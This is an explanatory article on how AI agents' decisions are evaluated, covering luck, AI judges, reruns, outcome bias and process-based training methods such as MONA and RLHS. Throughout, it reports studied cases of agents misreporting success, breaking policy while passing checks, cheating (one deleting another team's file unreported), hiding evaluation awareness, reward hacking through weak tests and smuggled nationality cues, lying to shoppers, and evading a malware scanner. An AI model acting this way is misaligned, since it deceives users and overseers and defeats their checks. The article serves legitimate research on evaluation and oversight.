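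Selecting the best settings can produce an impressive record by luck. Xu and colleagues note that the risk setting for FinMem, a well-known system, was chosen because it earned the most in the test period itself. They also describe a researcher who tries 12 versions of an agent, combining four prompts with three memory settings. If no version has any skill, each has a 5% chance of passing a test of skill by luck, and the results are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. If the researcher runs each version five times and reports the best single run, that chance rises to 95%, because there are now 60 runs that could pass by luck. Versions that trade in the same market are not independent, which lowers these figures, but the best of many runs will still look better than it is.

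The review covers deliberately chosen papers, so it cannot show how common these gaps are in the field. A gap in a paper's documentation doesn't prove that its profits were luck.

AI agents that analyze results can be fooled by luck too. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated data sets, each with 700 months of stock returns and eight possible predictors. No predictor worked in 110 of the data sets, but the agents still said they could beat a simple historical average in 16–44% of these, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test.

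Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if they could rule out luck at the 5% level, counting everything they had tried. Their rate of false claims fell to 0–3%, but they also missed more real predictors. Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. A company that asks an agent to interpret a success record should say how strong the evidence has to be and check what the agent misses under that standard.

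### Taking luck out of the score

The simplest way to reduce luck in a comparison is to give both agents the same tasks, so that neither gets ahead by drawing easier ones. In the earlier example, with success rates of 90% and 80%, the company needed about 200 runs of each agent on separate tasks. If the agents share tasks, and the weaker one never succeeds where the stronger one fails, about 80 tasks are enough. If one agent's success on a task is unrelated to the other's, sharing tasks hardly reduces the number needed.

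Evaluators can also score an agent's beliefs instead of its results. Suppose two agents each state the probability that supplier A will deliver late before an order is placed, and the true probability is 10%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the delivery is late and 0 if it is on time.

| Stated risk of delay | Score if on time | Score if late | Average score |
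|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

One result can still mislead, because the agent that states the true risk scores worse than the pessimist on every late order. But it has the best average, and about 70 shared orders would give an 80% chance of telling the two apart. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a type of formula that also rewards paid experts for honest forecasts. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that such rules discourage unjustified confidence. They also cite a forecasting competition that highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions. A purchasing agent could know the exact risk for each supplier and still order from the wrong one.

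Statisticians can also subtract luck directly with a control variate, a quantity that moves with the result but has a known average. AIVAT, a method for evaluating poker players, works this way. Suppose an agent has bet everything with one card to come and has an 80% chance of winning a $200 pot. Its position is worth $160 before the card. If it wins, it was lucky by $40, and if it loses, it was unlucky by $160. Subtracting the luck gives a score of $160 either way. The luck averages zero (0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $160), so removing it does not bias the score.

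The method works even with poor estimates of what each position is worth. Suppose the evaluator wrongly values the position at $150 after a winning card and $30 after a losing card. These values average 0.8 × $150 + 0.2 × $30 = $126, so the estimated luck is +$24 or −$96, which still averages zero. The adjusted results are $176 for a win and $96 for a loss. They average $160, the same as the raw results of $200 and $0, but vary 40% as much. The number of hands needed depends on the square of that variation, so the evaluator would need about a sixth as many.

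AIVAT applies this correction throughout a hand. It also removes the luck in a player's own random choices, if the evaluator knows the probabilities the player used. Both corrections require the right probabilities. In poker, these follow from the deck and the players' strategies, but a company rarely knows how likely a port was to close. If it guesses wrong, the correction no longer averages zero and can bias the agent's score.

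### Successes that hide mistakes

None of these methods helps when the agent's mistake did not affect the result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such mistakes in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated shop or airline. The test mainly checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. It would give full marks for a refund the customer was entitled to, even if the agent never checked eligibility.

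The researchers had three models from 2025 attempt each task four times. An AI judge then checked whether the agent in each run had followed the company's policy, described the policy correctly, done what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of these checks a "corrupt success".

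| Model | Type of task | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

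In the retail tasks, Mistral's model beat Kimi on the usual success rate but fell behind once violations counted. A company choosing between them by results alone would have picked the model that broke the rules more often.

The figures have some weaknesses. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it had the best results. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94–95% of them. This shows that few of those judgments were wrong, but not how many violations the judge missed. The checks also count a minor misstatement as heavily as a forbidden refund.

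Some of these violations affected the customer. When an agent invented a price or a confirmation number, for example, the database was right but the customer was misinformed, so a broader measure of results would have caught the problem. But an unauthorized refund to a customer who turns out to be eligible has no bad result, so only a record of the steps can reveal it.

Sometimes the recorded success is false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 runs of a later version of the same test. In 36% of the failed runs, the agent told the customer in its last message that the task was done. In the retail tasks, the true success rate was 78%, but a company that relied on the agent's last messages would have recorded about 88%. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, only 3% of the failures ended with a false claim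 of success. Having someone other than the agent confirm the result may therefore help, although the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

An agent can also raise its success rate by cheating. Suppose an honest agent completes 70% of its tasks. Another can complete only 60% honestly, but it cheats on half of the rest without anyone noticing, so its recorded success rate is 80%.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file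 that another team was still using, and did not report it. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted the run as a success.

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so a rate of 0.8% probably represents only a few runs. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, but a gap of one or two percentage points between leading models could be. The rates also depend on the scenarios, so they don't show how often an agent would cheat at a particular company.

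The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range of cheating rates in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. AISI describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

### Can an AI judge find the hidden mistakes?

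Most companies cannot have people read every run, so they may use an AI judge. How well this works depends on what the judge can see and what it has to check. To test this, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge*. A fixed script handles each customer's request correctly, from confirming their identity to issuing the refund and writing the reply. Mohammadi then inserted a single fault into copies of these runs, so every faulty run had a matching correct run. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones.

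A judge may flag many faulty runs only because it flags many runs of any kind. To correct for this, Mohammadi subtracts the share of clean twins that the judge flags from the share of faulty runs that it flags. A judge that cannot tell the two apart scores zero, however many faulty runs it flags.

The table compares two judges that used the same mid-sized open model, Qwen 2.5 14B. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other received every step and instructions to check each one.

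| Fault | Reply-only judge: flagged | Difference from clean twins | Step-by-step judge: flagged | Difference from clean twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, but same result and reply | 43% | 0 points | 100% | +100 points |
| Wrong refund, but same reply | 73% | 0 points | 100% | +100 points |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 50% | +16 points | 18% | +18 points |
| Stopped too early | 100% | +66 points | 96% | +96 points |

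In the top two rows, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean twin, so it could not have detected the fault. It still flagged many of the faulty runs because it tended to flag certain kinds of request, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Without the clean twins, someone could have credited it with catching 43% of the faults that left no trace in the result.

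The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only whether the reply was acceptable, the gap between its results on faulty runs and on their clean twins fell from 100 to 69 points for faults that did not change the reply. The step-by-step judge often checked the steps, found them correct and overlooked an invented promise at the end. Of four such promises, it caught one all 8 times and the other three only once in a combined 42 runs.

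The step-by-step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. (Dividing 3 by the 100 clean runs gives 3%, but Mohammadi's figure uses a slightly stricter limit.) If 5% of a company's runs had faults and the false-alarm rate were 3.6%, nearly half of the judge's warnings would be wrong.

Inserted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When the same Qwen model acted as the agent in 60 runs, a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all from stopping too early. A rerun of the step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of those 13, although the original run had caught 48 of the 50 inserted faults of this type. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result is a reason to test a judge on an agent's real mistakes before relying on it.

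Stronger judges do not necessarily solve the problem of false claims. Advani tried five models as judges, with several sets of instructions. Given one real success and one false one, the best judge picked out the false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program that had learned which words tend to accompany false claims did so 83% of the time. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident, so a misleading signal can outweigh the evidence in the log, as it can when AI judges show outcome bias.

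### Running the same decision again

A company can restore an AI agent to an earlier point, with the same files, instructions and notes, and let it decide again. This is rarely possible with people, who remember what they chose and how it turned out.

Rerunning an agent can show whether it made a good choice by luck. In an earlier example, a careful purchasing agent always picked supplier A and a careless one picked A or B at random. After seeing one choice of A, the manager could be only 67% sure that the agent was careful. If she reruns the agent ten times from the moment before the order and it picks A every time, she can be more than 99.9% sure, even without knowing whether any part arrived on time.

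She can also make the agent take the other option. Suppose a coding agent must choose between two ways of fixing a bug. The company can copy the code as it was before the choice, try one fix in each copy and run the same tests on both. If the tests always give the same answer for the same code, the company learns both potential outcomes and can tell whether the choice made a difference in that case. Using identical copies ensures that nothing else has changed, which Holland's light switch example had to assume.

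This works only for the parts of the world that the company can copy. Rerunning the purchasing agent does not repeat the supplier's delivery or undo emails already sent. Xu and colleagues make the same point about trading agents. A hundred reruns show how much the agent's behavior varies, but they all take place in the same market, so they don't show how the agent would do in a different one.

Reruns of one task are also weaker evidence than runs of different tasks. In the retail tasks that Cao and colleagues studied, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, four runs of the same task would all have succeeded about 39% of the time (0.79⁴). The actual figure was 58%, because some tasks were consistently easier for GPT-5 than others. A company can therefore predict performance on new work better from 200 different tasks than from 50 tasks run four times each.

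The agent also has to stay the same. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model and material, but on a newer version of the software that runs the model. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the share flagged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Customers of commercial models may not know whether the model has changed. Liu notes that OpenAI offered two of the models in that study only under undated names, so the models behind them could change.

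The problem is harder when the agent can tell that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy research institute, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, its reruns will not show how it behaves in real work. More reruns can't fix this, because each will contain the same clue, such as an old date or a supplier that never answers.

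The suspicion may not appear in the log either. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in only 2.3% of interactions that it knew it was being evaluated. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

A company can check for this problem by comparing reruns with real work. Suppose its records show that the purchasing agent skips the fraud check on 2% of real orders. If the agent behaves the same way in reruns of a representative set of 300 orders, there is about a 0.2% chance that it will never skip the check. If it never skips the check in the reruns, the agent is probably more careful when it suspects a test, and the company should give more weight to the real orders. For this comparison, the company must record what the agent did on each order as well as whether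 the part arrived on time.

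## Should an AI system be judged by its plans or by its results?

People who judge an AI system by its results may reward luck, and people who judge it by its plans may reward a persuasive description of a bad choice. These mistakes matter most in training, because the system learns to repeat whatever earns a reward.

### What does a system learn from its results?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. An outcome-based reward depends only on the final result. Suppose the purchasing agent learns this way, receiving one point for each part that arrives on time and none for a late one. Luck adds noise to the reward, but the noise averages out over many orders. After ten orders from each supplier, B will have a better record than A about 7% of the time by luck. After 100 orders from each,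 the chance of that is below one in 1,000.

A rater with outcome bias does little lasting harm in this example. If the manager approves every punctual order and criticizes every late one, she is unfair to the agent on individual orders, but she still approves A 90% of the time and B only 70%. Her bias does lasting harm when it favors an option that is worse on average, and more ratings won't correct that error because each one repeats it.

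Suppose a system has to choose between two investments, and the market is equally likely to end up in any of six states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A pays | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 | $35.00 |
| Option B pays | $15 | $25 | $35 | $45 | $55 | $10 | $30.83 |
| Better result | B | B | B | B | B | A | |

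A is the better choice for anyone who prefers more money to less. It has the higher average payout, and it is at least as likely as B to pay more than any given sum. For example, A pays more than $15 in five states, while B does in four. Economists say that A "dominates" B.

But B turns out better in five states out of six, so a rater who approves whichever option turned out better will approve B 83% of the time and A only 17%. The system will learn to choose B, which costs $4.17 per decision on average, and further training will only make it choose B more consistently. This rater sees what both options paid in every case, so the problem isn't caused by missing alternatives.

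The rater mistakenly counts wins and ignores their size. B wins by $5 five times and loses by $50 once. If the reward were the money earned, the system would learn to choose A. Outcome-based reward can therefore work well when somebody can measure the whole result, and it can fail when a person's approval is used instead. The same rater would teach the purchasing agent to skip its $1 fraud check, since skipping it nearly always turns out better.

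### Do people really reward the worse option?

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, tested this in a laboratory in Toulouse. One participant, the chooser, picked one of two lotteries for another participant, the client, who kept the winnings. The client then decided whether a €10 bonus went to the chooser or to a randomly selected stranger, so clients could not save money by withholding it from the chooser. In one pair of lotteries, a wheel of fortune picked one of three equally likely results.

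| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | €19.98 | €10.76 | €1.54 | €10.76 |
| Worse lottery | €1.09 | €19.53 | €10.31 | €10.31 |

The better lottery pays 45 cents more at the top, in the middle and at the bottom of its range, but the worse one pays more in two cases out of three. The 73 clients who could take the result into account gave the bonus to choosers of the worse lottery 67% of the time and to choosers of the better one 61% of the time, a small but statistically significant gap. Clients who later picked lotteries for themselves took the better one 94% of the time across all the pairs, so the gap did not reflect a preference for the worse lottery. When Loewenfeld rearranged the same payoffs so that the better lottery paid more two times out of three, choosers of the worse lottery no longer got the bonus more often.

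Another 68 clients had to set the bonus before learning the result. Across four pairs of lotteries, they rewarded the better choice 86% of the time and the worse one 34%.

Loewenfeld models a partly biased client with a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, which is the weight the client gives to the actual results. If the client cares only about the amount of money, the chooser gets the bonus when

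λ × (chosen result − other result) + (1 − λ) × (chosen average − other average) > 0

In the six-state example, a rater who follows this rule approves B in the first five states if 5λ is greater than 4.17(1 − λ), that is, if λ is above about 0.45. Below that value, the rater always approves A and never B. A mild bias would therefore do no harm in this example, but a stronger one would train the system to make the wrong choice every time.

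Loewenfeld estimates a λ of 0.59 for the typical client, but most individuals were close to either completely biased or completely unbiased. If every rater were at one of these extremes, B would earn more approval than A once more than 60% of raters were biased. Loewenfeld estimates that 66% or 80% of clients were biased, depending on how the model treats random error. This is only a rough guide to AI training, because the clients were mostly students judging lotteries. Clients who took longer over their decisions, or who scored higher on a test of careful thinking, tended to show less bias, so the choice of raters may matter.

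The choosers often anticipated the problem. For the pair in the table, most expected a better chance of the bonus if they picked the worse lottery, yet most picked the better one. Those who expected this and picked the worse lottery tended to score well on the thinking test. Among people who expected the worse lottery to improve their chance of the bonus, all three with the lowest score chose the better lottery, compared with 29% of the 14 with the highest score. An AI system would not need to anticipate how it will be judged to learn to pick the worse option, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward.

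For an online study, Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, planned two tests of whether people would stop rewarding the worse option once they saw the effects. Some choosers would face the same client's bonus decisions 15 times per choice, so that those decisions could shape what they chose. Clients would also see a summary of the incentives they had created and could revise their decisions. The perverse incentives appeared online as well, and drawing attention to them did not eliminate them.

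### Rewarding the plan instead

Process-based feedback trains a model using a judgment of its steps or plan. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) credit Uesato and colleagues (2022) with proposing rewards for individual steps in work on math word problems, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) with developing the idea. A model can reach the right answer to a math problem by making two errors that cancel out. Outcome-based reward would reinforce both errors, much as a test that checks only the final database counts corrupt successes as passes.

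Rewarding each step is not enough if the system can use one step to raise its reward for a later one. Suppose the purchasing agent first records the date by which the factory needs a part and then orders the part from supplier A. An overseer scores the recorded date for usefulness, and a computer scores the order as on time or late. If the agent records a date a week too late, a delivery up to a week late will be scored as on time. The overseer doesn't notice the trick but scores the later date as slightly less useful.

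| Date the agent records | Reward for the date | Expected reward for the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True date | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| A week too late | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, often with less weight on distant ones. An agent trained this way would therefore learn to record the false date. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step reward hacking when it requires at least two steps.

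Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent at each step on that step's own reward and ignores the rewards for later steps. In the example, the agent would compare 1.00 with 0.95 and record the true date. To keep the agent from becoming shortsighted, the reward for each step includes the overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. The overseer must not prefer the false date, but does not have to detect the trick. The forecast also must not use what happened after the step.

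Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better, although both methods used the same rewards.

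In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's application neutrally when the correct answer was to accept her. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model wrote that her spare income "needs careful consideration". The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

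In the third setting, an agent on a simple grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In a further test on the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and they based the summary's approval on how well the copy did. The smuggling came back, even though the training was still shortsighted. Anyone who uses MONA therefore has to keep results out of both the approval and the later rewards.

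These experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers designed each setting to contain a trick, and the two with language models had only two steps. In the programming task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

MONA cannot stop a trick that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the expected tests and prints the right answers. Developers also have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate, and somebody has to supply all those evaluations. The system won't learn a brilliant plan if the overseer cannot see why it is good.

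### Feedback that comes too early

People can also be wrong about a plan because the AI system has misled them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings. People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, so the rating depends partly on the outcome they expect. A chatbot can raise their expectations by exaggerating, which earns it a better rating but may leave them worse off.

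The researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers in an invented store. Only the models had access to each product's features. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did.

Liang and colleagues scored the shopper's real benefit as −1 for a purchase that did not meet the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest cost $400 would score 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero.

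Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated consequence before it gives a rating, such as finding out that the television lacks 8K. A larger Llama model played both the shopper and the rater during training. The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people.

| Average result for participants | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated result |
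|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a company could not have used their early ratings to tell which one was lying.

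This does not justify outcome bias, because the television's resolution did not depend on luck and gave raters new information about the advice. If simulated results did depend on luck, seeing only one could mislead raters. In the six-state example, a rater who saw one random state would prefer B's result five times out of six, but a rater who saw all six could add them up and find that A paid $210 and B $185. RLHS might therefore work better for risky decisions if raters saw many simulated results, though Liang and colleagues did not test that.

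Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS but still prefer feedback that isn't based on results. They class lying about a television as a single-step trick, so they would leave it to other methods, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers. They worry that feedback based on results would bring back multi-step tricks, as it did in their loan experiment.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different failures. The shopping chatbot misled people who lacked a fact that the result revealed. The loan model chose its first step to make a later result look good, and using that result made matters worse. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages. A developer choosing between the methods should ask whether the system can more easily manipulate the rater's expectations or the results.

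### What happens as AI systems become more capable?

More capable systems may make plans that nobody can assess. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. If AI systems find similar moves in engineering or business, judging them by their plans could lead overseers to reject their best ideas.

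Overseers might instead start approving plans they don't understand. The system would then earn rewards for plans that look good, which is the shopping chatbot's problem on a larger scale. Overseers could get help from other AI systems or break plans into smaller steps, but a series of harmless-looking steps can still add up to a harmful plan.

Results become less useful as decisions get bigger. Go is close to the ideal case for outcome-based reward, because the rules settle who won, games are short, and a program can play as many as needed. An AI system that chooses factory sites might make ten decisions a year and wait much longer to learn how each turned out. At that pace, it would take about 20 years to collect the 200 or so results per system needed to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. A one-off decision, such as a national tax cut, may have no comparable case at all.

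A capable system can also interfere with the measurement of its results. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner might catch the code. But if the agent loses reward for each alarm, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, leaving a record of high profits and no alarms.

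When a plan is hard to understand, a high reward may mean that the system has found something people missed, as AlphaGo did, or that the measurement has failed in a situation nobody anticipated. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot count on telling the difference, and would rather lose some good plans than risk having the system learn harmful ones. Their argument is strongest for decisions that could do serious or permanent damage, because a bad result then comes too late to learn from. It is much weaker for decisions about office supplies, where mistakes do little harm and good measurements are plentiful.

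Developers can also choose a middle option, a variant of MONA that counts the rewards for a set number of future steps and relies on approval for everything after that. On the grid with the camera, counting more steps made cheating more likely, but it also helped the agent finish the task when the overseer's forecasts were poor. Even with quite inaccurate forecasts, some settings produced good performance without cheating. A language model doing real work has far more options than an agent pushing two boxes, so a safe setting may not always exist.

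In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to justify its drawbacks. Their advice assumed that agents could do little damage. That assumption no longer holds after the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, although MONA might not have prevented those break-ins.

### Reviewing a sealed record

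A company can also review decisions afterward without letting the reviewer see the results. When the purchasing agent places an order, the company's software saves a file that nobody can change, containing the options, the figures the agent had and the choice it made. Weeks later, a reviewer grades the choice from that file alone. Unlike approval in advance, a later review doesn't slow the agent down, and the reviewer can take as long as needed. But a later review cannot stop a bad order, so it suits decisions that the company can afford to get wrong occasionally.

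The closest test of this idea comes from Loewenfeld's experiment, in which some clients set the bonus before they knew the result. Even they sometimes rewarded the worse lottery, because people can judge badly even when they don't know the result. The company also can't rely on reviewers to avoid looking at the result, as Brownback and Kuhn's dice game showed.

The way the company picks cases can reveal the result to the reviewer. Suppose it reviews every late order from supplier A but only 1% of the punctual ones. If about 100 of 1,000 orders were late, the reviewer would get those 100 and about nine punctual ones, and could be right 92% of the time by always guessing "late". Picking orders at random avoids this and also catches bad decisions that turned out well. Some results are impossible to hide, however, such as whether the banks failed, because everyone will know.

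The file must also contain more than the agent's own account. If the shopping chatbot had written the record, a reviewer who couldn't see the result would have believed its lie that the television had 8K resolution and graded the advice as excellent. The company should therefore save the product data or the supplier's records directly from their source.

As a further safeguard, the reviewer could submit a grade before seeing the result, then change it only if the result reveals that the record was false or left out something the agent knew. She could lower the grade for a television that turned out to lack 8K if the product data had shown this all along, but not for a late delivery from a supplier that really does deliver on time 90% of the time. None of the experiments described here tested this procedure, and some reviewers would probably find excuses to mark down unlucky choices. But the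 company would have both grades on file, so it could check how often a bad result led to a lower grade and whether the stated reason was good.

The first grade could also serve as the approval in MONA. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from slow methods, even whole research projects, as long as it does not use the actual result. The second grade would break that rule. If it affected training, the agent could get more reward by keeping evidence against its record from being found. A company could train the agent on the first grade alone and use the second to decide how much freedom to give it.
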